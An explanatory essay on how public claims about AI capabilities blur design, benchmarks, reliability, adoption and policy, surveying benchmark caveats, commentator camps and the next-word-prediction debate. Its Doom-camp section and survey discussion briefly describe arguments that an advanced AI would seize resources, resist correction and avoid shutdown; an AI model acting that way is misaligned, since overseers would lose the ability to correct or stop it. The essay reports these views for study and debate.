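# Technical nuance in the public debate about AI capabilities

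## What is being claimed when someone says what AI can do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that performs tasks people associate with intelligence, such as writing, translating, recognising images or planning a series of actions. Most of the current public argument is about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. People disagree about what these systems can do, whether they will take jobs, who will profit and whether governments should restrict them. They often argue about all of these questions at once, using a short sentence such as "AI can write software". Such a sentence combines several claims, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

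### Basic terms

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had about 175 billion of them, according to *Jagged Intelligence*, The Yale Review's introductory essay on these systems.

Training sets the model's weights. A separate program feeds the model a stretch of text with the last word missing, compares the model's guess with the real word, and adjusts the weights to make the real word more probable. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text. (What next-word prediction implies about ability is a separate dispute.) Then they train the model further, partly on the choices of human workers who pick the best of several answers. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) describes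 another stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model works through thousands of problems and learns which methods lead to the right answer.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools for searching the web, editing files or running code, so it can act as well as answer. Engineers call the software around the model a harness. It determines which tools the model can use and what carries over from one request to the next, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. A product, such as ChatGPT, is what the customer uses, and it may contain several models.

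A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from real software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives a project's code from before a repair and a description of the fault, then writes a patch. An automated grader runs one set of tests to check whether the patch fixed the fault and another to check whether it broke anything else. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks are flawed. OpenAI has found that tests in benchmarks of this type can be too strict, because their writers meant to check one particular repair and not every correct one.

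Capability is what a system can do under stated test conditions. Reliability is how often it succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task. Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks five times each and both succeed in 60% of attempts, so a benchmark that reports only average success gives them the same score. The first agent always completes the same six tasks and never completes the other four. The second completes every task three times out of five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages this over all tasks. The first agent gets 1, the highest possible score, and the second gets (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. An employer could give the first agent the six kinds of work it always completes without checking the results, but someone would have to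 check everything the second agent did.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. The study used only two benchmarks, and a different harness might have produced different results. Still, it seems right that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an unattended system.

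### From mechanism to policy

At least six claims can hide in a statement about what AI can do, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

1. How the system works: its design and training.
2. What it scores in tests: a benchmark result, with the conditions stated.
3. How reliably it does a real task: repeated trials, judged by people who would have to use the result.
4. Whether organisations adopt it: records of actual use.
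5. What that does to output and jobs: a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.
6. Whether this is good and what anyone should do: evidence about consequences, plus a judgement about whose interests count.

Morris (2026) makes a similar separation in *VET*, a framework for analysing public talk about AI. It distinguishes whether people present AI as good or bad, how effective they think it is, and how fast they expect technical progress, adoption and impact to come. Morris uses self-driving cars to warn against conflating these. The technology exists and has a better safety record than human drivers, but it has spread much more slowly than first forecast because of public attitudes, regulation and infrastructure.

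The list can be applied to the claim that "AI can write software". The way AI is trained gives good reason to expect it to do this well. The internet holds a great deal of code, and a program either passes its test or fails, which gives reinforcement learning the clear signal it needs. For the same reason, coding is a poor guide to other work. It "is not representative of everything AI does", as the economist Joshua Gans told Metz. But none of this provides a figure for how well AI writes software.

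The same model can get very different scores on different coding benchmarks. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model, released in September 2026, lists scores of 74.1% on one coding benchmark (DeepSWE), 57.9% on a second (Terminal-Bench 4.0) and 53.3% on the main part of a third (FrontierCode). A commentator can cite whichever score suits their argument, and it will mean little to a reader who does not know what the tasks were.

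Code that passes a test may also not be good enough for a project to accept. METR (2026), a research organisation, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified without knowing who or what had written them. Most of the changes had already passed the automated grader. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would have been rejected. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the fault.

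The study shows that, for the models it covered, the newest of which dated from late 2025, the test score overstated how much of the work was ready to use. METR warns against reading this as "half of AI code is useless". The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise.

Adoption is also a separate matter, since people may take up a tool that is unreliable or ignore one that works. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that roughly 4% of changes on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, came from a single AI tool, Claude Code. In the same work, 30 to 50% of the developers in an experiment said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This is strong evidence that the developers like the tools, but much weaker evidence that they produce more with them.

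METR's estimates of how AI affects developers' output have changed. In its first trial, in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a later round, which began in August 2025, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the developers keenest on AI refused to take part or withheld the tasks best suited to it. The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is out of date as a current figure.

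Faster coding does not necessarily mean faster delivery either. In *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, Dubach argues that deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it still hold teams back. Dubach cites the DORA research programme, which linked AI use to both more frequent delivery and more instability. A gain in output also does not translate directly into a change in the number of jobs, because most jobs combine many tasks and AI may take over only some of them. Economists' measures of exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up or perform, are therefore not forecasts of job loss.

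Even if a firm does need fewer junior programmers, whether that is good depends on what happens to those people, who keeps the savings and how much one values cheaper software. Two people could accept every figure above and still disagree about a tax or a ban.

### Jagged intelligence

Even within testing, an AI's performance on one task can be a poor guide to its performance on another. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, called this problem "jagged intelligence", observing that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems yet stumble on very simple ones. His example was a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. In *Phrase* (2026), a note on the term's history, O'Toole traces its likely inspiration to a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues, who wrote of a "jagged technological frontier". In their experiment with management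 consultants, AI improved work on some tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose abilities he described as highly correlated. Someone who wins mathematics prizes can be trusted to compare two decimals. Metz gives a later example in which leading chatbots were asked whether to walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away. They recommended walking, even though it was the car that needed the repair.

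Training explains part of the pattern. Models become strong at tasks where data is plentiful and a computer can check the answers, and these are not the tasks people find easy. Memorisation also matters. The Yale Review's essay reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and far worse on later ones. Exams for humans are designed for candidates who have not memorised much of the internet, so a pass is weaker evidence of what else a model can do.

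By one measure, though, a model's success on one test predicts its success on another fairly well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examined 19 models on five benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40 to 60% usual for people. (The title refers to "g", psychologists' name for general intelligence.) *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that the figure was 75%.

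The two findings are compatible, because a correlation across models doesn't reflect how hard each test is. Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 100% on competition mathematics and 10, 20 and 30% on questions about everyday errands. The scores correlate perfectly, but the best model still gets most of the errand questions wrong. Comparisons with people are mixed. *CogBattery* (2026) set 54 models cognitive tasks for which human results existed. Working-memory scores correlated more weakly in models than in people (0.08 against 0.32). Compared with two other human groups, the models showed higher correlations for five of six pairs of tasks, but the difference was reliable for only one pair. So it is too strong to say that skills go together less in models than in people. It is safer to say that a better model tends to be better at most things, but that one impressive answer is a poor guide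 to whether the same model can do something that looks easier to a human.

People use a model's right or wrong answer to one question to guess how it will do on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because their good answers led people to trust them on questions they got wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reaches a related theoretical conclusion, that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if its users cannot see where the errors lie.

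### Which system?

Two people who disagree about "AI" may also have different systems in mind, because free and paid accounts can use different models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the October update gave GPT-6 Luna to users of the Free and Go plans and GPT-6 Sol to users of other paid plans, while GPT-6 Astra was available through the "Pro" reasoning option. In the previous generation, Luna was the smallest model of its family, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*. A failure on a free account is therefore a failure by Luna, and the best model on sale may or may not fail at the same task.

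A claim about the best public model also differs from a claim about the same model with extra software. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Both runs used the same weights, and the higher-scoring one cost less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect for an earlier model. Both Astra scores are legitimate. The standard harness compares rival models on equal terms, and OpenAI's shows what the model can do with features its maker designed for it. When ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its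 own code, it described the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Some models are not yet available to the public. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems, which an internal version of Astra had found before the model's release. That week, a mathematician reading those proofs and a student annoyed with a free chatbot could have given contradictory reports of what AI can do, and both could have been accurate about the model they described.

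As of December 2026, the strongest systems prove new theorems, find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their performance remains uneven. At its September launch, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Claims about limits go out of date quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March, every leading system scored below 1%, according to a *Research & Development World* report on Astra's result (Buntz, 2026). Metz's April report that none had mastered it was correct at the time but wrong by September.

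### What counts as nuance

From here on, nuance means detail whose removal would change what a reader concludes. The harness behind Astra's 99.9% counts, because a reader who does not know about it will compare that score with another model's result under different conditions. The single attempt in METR's code review also counts, because a reader who does not know about it may decide that AI code cannot be made acceptable. Specialists may want the names of the projects whose maintainers took part, but most readers would conclude the same thing without them.

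## Which camps do commentators on AI fall into?

Commentators rarely argue about one claim at a time. People who think AI is weak usually also expect it to improve slowly, and people who expect rapid progress tend to have a firm view on whether to welcome it. Morris designed the VET framework to sort these combinations of beliefs by valence (good or bad), effectiveness and trajectory (the expected speed of change).

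Morris finds four common narratives in American media. Hype presents AI as good, powerful and improving quickly. Doom presents it as equally powerful and fast-improving, but dangerous. Denial presents it as harmful, ineffective and improving slowly. Normalcy presents it in neutral to positive terms, as moderately effective, with change coming gradually. A camp is a loose group of commentators who share one of these narratives, and many people belong to more than one.

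### The case for each narrative

Commentators in the camp unflatteringly labelled "hype" start from what AI could do about disease and poverty. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, argues that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He imagines many copies of a very capable system doing research at once, but expects progress to take years rather than weeks because of slow experiments, scarce data and human institutions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was bolder about timing in "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), writing that "the takeoff has started".

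The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen bases a moral argument on similar hopes. He writes in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented a form of murder. According to Prospect, a British magazine, the manifesto condemns people who worry about "tech ethics" or "risk management" for wanting "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death".

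Andreessen counts the deaths that delay would cause but not any that haste would cause. His conclusion follows only if going faster does not make a catastrophe more likely, which his opponents dispute. Amodei's version is more careful, but Morris has an objection that applies to both: a scientific advance does not solve a social problem by itself. Vaccines did not end the COVID-19 pandemic, because many poorer countries could not get them and many people who could get them refused.

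The argument for Doom starts from the fact that developers train an AI model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply specify the goals it ends up with. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. (Specialists call this instrumental convergence.) A system far more capable than people would therefore have reason to take what people need and to resist correction, and people could not stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, put this conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

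Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks, give this camp much of its scientific standing, though Hinton at least is less certain of catastrophe than Yudkowsky. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, lists personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which people in the field call "p(doom)": over 95% for Yudkowsky, 50% for Hinton, 10 to 25% for Amodei (including deliberate misuse) and 0% for Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio. These figures are rough, since Hinton has also said 10% and 20%, according to Morris.

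Morris objects that Doom stories rely on thought experiments and may lead the public to overestimate "extremely low-probability events". But that probability is disputed, and AI researchers do not generally put it that low. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at the public event, held at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5% before it began.

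Morris also worries that talk of extinction distracts from nearer problems such as jobs and health, but concedes that the evidence so far suggests such stories raise fear of extinction without lowering concern about other risks. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people rank extinction last among their possible concerns about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships.

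Morris's main example of Denial is *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They argue that the name "artificial intelligence" misleads customers, because chatbots produce fluent text by statistical means and understand none of it. They prefer the term "synthetic text-extruding machines". They also object to how institutions use AI, as when an employer replaces staff with a system that does the job worse, or a police force or welfare office automates decisions with software that has absorbed racial bias from its training data.

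Morris sees a tension in Denial because it presents AI as both ineffective and a threat, but these claims are more compatible than she allows. A face-recognition system that often picks the wrong person is harmful because the police use it despite its inaccuracy. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, an essay by a self-described sceptic, bases its argument on present harms that don't require AI to be powerful, such as invented court cases and faulty licence-plate readers.

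Her better objection is that AI should be compared with the people who do the work now. A diagnostic system that makes mistakes may still help patients if it makes fewer than doctors do, and a biased system may be less biased than the officials it assists, and easier to audit. Denial is also hard to sustain as a claim about performance now that AI has proved new theorems and found serious software flaws that human experts had missed, though someone can still deny that the system understands its proofs.

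Morris puts Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, in the same camp, which is understandable given headlines such as "Turns out Generative AI was a scam" (2026). But while Bender and Hanna doubt that any computer system can be intelligent, Marcus objects to building such systems by training ever larger neural networks on ever more data. He favours neuro-symbolic methods, which add explicit knowledge and rules of logic. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, an earlier overview of the sceptics by one of them, describes him as having a genuine love for AI and for what it might become.

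Marcus is easier to prove wrong than Bender and Hanna because his forecast about one method could turn out to be false. The results in mathematics count against his low opinion of current systems, but the systems' reliability has improved much less than their accuracy, which supports his view.

The Normalcy camp takes its name from "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They compare AI with electricity and the personal computer, which took decades to reach most people and to produce measurable productivity gains. A better model shortens only some of the steps in adopting a new tool. Businesses have to learn how to fit it into their work, wait until it is cheap and reliable enough, and deal with regulators, unions and an uneasy public.

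Although Normalcy is the least extreme of the four, Morris thinks it could leave the public unprepared. She points to new mathematical results, Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model because it found so many critical software flaws, and the AI companies' plan to use AI to speed up their own research. These are evidence of fast technical progress, but Normalcy is mainly a forecast of slow adoption. She also cites evidence of adoption, namely the spread of coding tools, layoffs at software companies and slower hiring of junior programmers. This is relevant, but it comes from an industry where AI is unusually good at the work and the staff are unusually willing to try it, so hospitals and tax offices may adopt it more slowly.

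### What opposed camps share

The Hype and Doom camps disagree about whether AI will be good for people but agree about almost everything else. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Bengio all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Morris, some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, but headlines gave the impression that experts thought extinction might be near.

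Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability gains overwhelming military and economic power. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of that AI and probably die out. Supporters of these two doctrines have similar expectations about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether its makers will find a way to control it in time. The third doctrine, replacement, covers everyone, optimist or pessimist, who expects AI to take over human tasks without overturning the economy or the system of states.

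The Doom and Denial camps both oppose the AI companies but disagree about what the companies are doing wrong. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to limit the harm AI does to society. They thought the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored damage the industry was already causing. Bristow and her colleagues call the two sides "AI Safety" and "AI Ethics", and stress that they overlap.

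### Three maps of the same people

News organisations' maps of the field differ from Morris's and from one another. *Doomers and boosters*, written by the news agency AFP and published by eNCA in September 2026, divides the field into doomers, accelerationists (who want AI to advance as fast as possible) and a cautious middle made up largely of big technology companies. The table compares AFP's placements with those on Morris's map and the sceptics' own map. A dash means that the person is not on that map.

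| Person | Morris | AFP, via eNCA | *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Hype | Doomer | – |
| Sam Altman | Hype | Cautious middle | – |
| Marc Andreessen | Hype | Accelerationist | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Doom | Doomer | – |
| Yann LeCun | – | Accelerationist | Close to the sceptics |
| Gary Marcus | Denial | – | A wing of his own |
| Emily Bender | Denial | – | Critics of corporate power and social harm |
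| Narayanan and Kapoor | Normalcy | – | Moderates, sceptical of doom |

The most striking case is Amodei, whom Morris judges by his essay on what AI could achieve, and AFP by his warnings and his reasons for leaving OpenAI, which he thought was not taking the dangers seriously enough. Both descriptions are fair, because he thinks that AI could be wonderful and that it has perhaps a one in five chance of ending in catastrophe. A single positive or negative label leaves out part of his view. Elon Musk is hard to label for the same reason. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and he has since predicted that AI and robots will make work and money irrelevant within about a decade, which Morris counts as Hype.

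LeCun is grouped with the accelerationists because he dismisses talk of extinction. Sceptics place him close to their own camp because he thinks little of today's language models, and they place Bengio there too because he acknowledges the limits of current models. A person can consistently think that present systems are limited and future ones could be deadly, or, like LeCun, that present systems are poor and future ones are nothing to fear.

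The AFP column is also blank for everyone whom Morris places under Denial or Normalcy. AFP's map has no place for people who doubt that AI is powerful, so a reader who had only that map would conclude that everyone in the debate thinks it is. NPR's guide looks broader. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) rejects the picture of two opposing sides in favour of "a range of competing voices and ideologies". Three of the six people in the guide's illustration do not appear on AFP's map: Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who now runs an institute critical of the industry; the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon; and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

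*The three realities of AI* (Axios, April 2026) sorts people by what they do with AI rather than by what they predict. Power users run AI agents around the clock. Doubters know AI as a glitchy chatbot and do not use its full capabilities. Resisters understand the technology, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. Andrej Karpathy, who coined "jagged intelligence", exemplifies the power users. He says he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to groups of agents, and that many people judge AI by a single session with the free version of ChatGPT.

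This classification, unlike the others, recognizes that a free chatbot and a paid agent can be very different systems. But it defines every doubter as ill-informed. It leaves out a programmer who uses agents all day and concludes that they are unreliable, and a power user who is frightened by what the tools can do. Heavy users also don't learn much about economics or the risk of human extinction from using the tools.

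### Where the labels fail

Opponents coined or spread most of these names, and hardly anyone claims to favour hype or to be in denial. According to eNCA, accelerationists call the other side a well-financed doomsday "cult" and a front for companies that want to use regulation to crush their rivals. The exceptions are "skeptic" and "normal technology", which the people they describe chose for themselves.

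An opponent's label is most likely to be wrong when it attributes a belief. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* was a reply to the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had divided sceptics into those who think AI is "real and dangerous" and those who think it "is fake and it sucks". The reply lists groups of sceptics, including cognitive scientists, linguists, artists, teachers and social critics, and says whether each group thinks AI is fake. The answer is "no" for every group except a set of combative journalists and bloggers, for whom it is "kind of". Its author is a friend of several of these people and may flatter them. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that critics of AI think it does not work.

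Some critics of AI have no settled view on how well it works. Jasmine Sun, a writer whom Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, calls one such group "AI populists". They see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power at everyone else's expense, and in the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres. They clearly view AI negatively, but their complaint would be much the same however well it worked, so they could fit under either Doom or Denial. Political party doesn't reliably indicate where people stand on AI either. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side on an AI bill.

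Commentators' views also change. Dan Hendrycks, who helped to draft a Californian AI safety bill, raised his p(doom) from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. In April 2026, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that not everything would go well. The tone is far from that of "The Gentle Singularity", but this was hardly a change of camp, since he had signed the extinction statement three years before. AFP describes his company as talking about AI's dangers while continuing to accelerate.

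### Do AI experts form two camps?

All of these maps rest on what well-known people have published. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed less famous people. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their familiarity with various technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

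Field found two patterns in the answers. People who fit the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", thought that future AI would have no goals of its own, that anyone could switch it off if it misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who fit the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Those in the first group also wanted human-level AI sooner than those in the second.

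The patterns are real, but they do not show that experts divide into two camps, because similar correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly along a line from relaxed to alarmed. Many respondents also gave answers from both lists: 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about 20% must have agreed with both. These answers are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

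Field also suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But fewer than a quarter of respondents knew the term well, so the 15% comes from about 25 people at most. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety.

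To test the idea that sceptics simply have not heard the arguments, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. None of them changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea.

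The survey's results also call for caution because nine in ten people did not reply, and those who cared about the subject may have been more likely to. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that figure counts only those who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. It leaves out another group who knew a little or had only heard the name. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) simplifies the findings further, citing Field as having identified "two polarized camps" and shown that disagreement "follows partly from" experts' varying exposure to safety ideas.

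### What two rival groups agreed on

Two works published in April 2025 became standard references for opposite views of the future. One was *AI 2027*, by a group that included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The other was Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on normal technology. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, rejected six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI will be enough even if its goals are wrong.

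That July, some of the authors spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. In November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed eleven points on which both sides agreed.

Much of the agreement depends on how the authors define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They mean systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the most capable people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until something like that exists, and that nothing about strong AGI would be normal if it arrived and came into use within ten years. They therefore disagree mostly about whether and when it will come.

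They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website in 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They wanted companies to disclose more and governments to build up expertise. Even those whom critics call doomers agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

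The two camps still disagreed about where the obstacles lie. The *AI 2027* team thinks that a few benchmarks, especially those that imitate AI research, are good evidence of how close AI is to automating that research, after which progress would accelerate sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do a job, and that strong AGI could not be developed in a laboratory alone because it would need long experience in the world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In late 2025, three members of the *AI 2027* team had median forecasts for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their forecasts in April. Their views may have since changed.

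Both rival sides wrote that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within a year of that forecast, OpenAI's results on ten open problems had overtaken it, which meant that people famous for predicting rapid progress had underestimated it here.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit, in a passage quoted in the Asterisk version of the text, that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this becomes more likely if AI systems start to improve themselves. The two groups said they were working together on measurements that could show early which of the futures they described was coming.

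## Does "it only predicts the next word" tell us what a model can do?

The most common short description of a language model is that it predicts the next word. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay on how common this view has become in left-wing magazines, quotes the novelist Cory Doctorow's version, "AI is just a word guessing program". This is close to correct as a description of a model's output. People usually also mean that a word guesser cannot reason, understand or produce anything new, but that doesn't follow without a further argument.

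### How next-word prediction works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. "Unbelievable," for example, may become three tokens. The model receives each token as a list of numbers, without its letters. This is one reason chatbots used to miscount the letters in ordinary words.

For any stretch of text, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The Yale Review gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". "Deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities and "grapes" a very low one. Suppose a model gives "deserved" 40%, "expected" 30% and "grapes" 0.001%, and spreads the rest over other words. The real text continues with "expected". The training program scores the guess with a number called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability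 the model gave to the real word:

loss = −ln(0.30) ≈ 1.20

The program then adjusts the weights slightly. If the model now gives "expected" 35%, the loss falls to 1.05. If the real word had been "grapes", the loss would have been about 11.5, because the loss is large when the model gives the correct word almost no probability. Pretraining, the first stage of training, repeats this over trillions of tokens and lowers the average loss. When the model writes, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

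The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual next word, not on how the model arrived at it. A model can continue "The capital of France is" by memorising a common phrase, but to continue "36+59=" and every other sum on the internet, it would do better to learn to add. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, whether a memorised phrase, a crude rule of thumb or a general method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares this to evolution, which produced intricate organisms through simple principles.

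Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that predicting text well requires an understanding of the world. That may be too strong, since a model could predict a lot of text well by using shortcuts. But the claim that a predictor can only have learned which words go together is no better supported. To find out what a model has learned, researchers have to test it or examine its internal computations.

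### What later training adds

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given a question, it may respond with five more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Training on people's choices between answers turns it into a chatbot. Developers usually train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the second.

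Reinforcement learning on checkable problems replaces the human judge with a program. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a mathematics problem, and the program finds that three reach the right answer. Training makes the steps in those three more probable and the steps in the other seven less probable. Nobody has to write example solutions, so the model can come to rely on methods that were rare in its original training text.

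After this training, the model still produces a probability for each token, so "it predicts the next word" remains true of the output. But a probability of 35% now reflects how strongly training has favoured that token, rather than how often it would come next in ordinary text. Transformer similarly argues that the aim has shifted from the word most likely to appear on the internet to the response a person would prefer. For checkable problems, the aim is a correct answer, which earns the reward whether or not people like reading it. The "word guessing" description fits the original GPT-3 of 2020 much better than a current model.

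### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument against language models is about meaning and comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across, which usually concern something outside language. Training text contains only the expressions, or "form", so they conclude that learning to predict form cannot, even in principle, teach a system meaning.

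They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen an island. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers, successfully at first, during small talk. Then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with only some sticks to hand. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help.

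A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used the argument to explain why machine text seems to make sense. When people read a stranger's words, they automatically imagine the writer and what the writer meant. They do the same with a model's output, although nobody meant anything by it, so the coherence comes from the reader. The paper called the model a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data by probability, "without any reference to meaning". It also warned that people would trust such text, that the text would repeat the prejudices of the internet, and that researchers would mistake high scores on language tests for progress towards understanding. At the time, models often got those scores by exploiting accidental cues in the questions.

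Even if Bender and her colleagues are entirely right about meaning, it doesn't follow that a model must perform badly. A pocket calculator has no communicative intents, yet it adds better than any accountant. Getting from "no meaning" to "cannot do this task" requires another premise, that the task can't be done without meaning.

The octopus story does contain such a premise, because the octopus is supposed to fail when the bear arrives. That failure looked plausible in 2020, and Bender and Koller printed the useless replies that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave to the same plea. A current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender can answer that the chatbot doesn't mean anything by it, which may be right, but then the argument no longer predicts any failure that an islander would notice.

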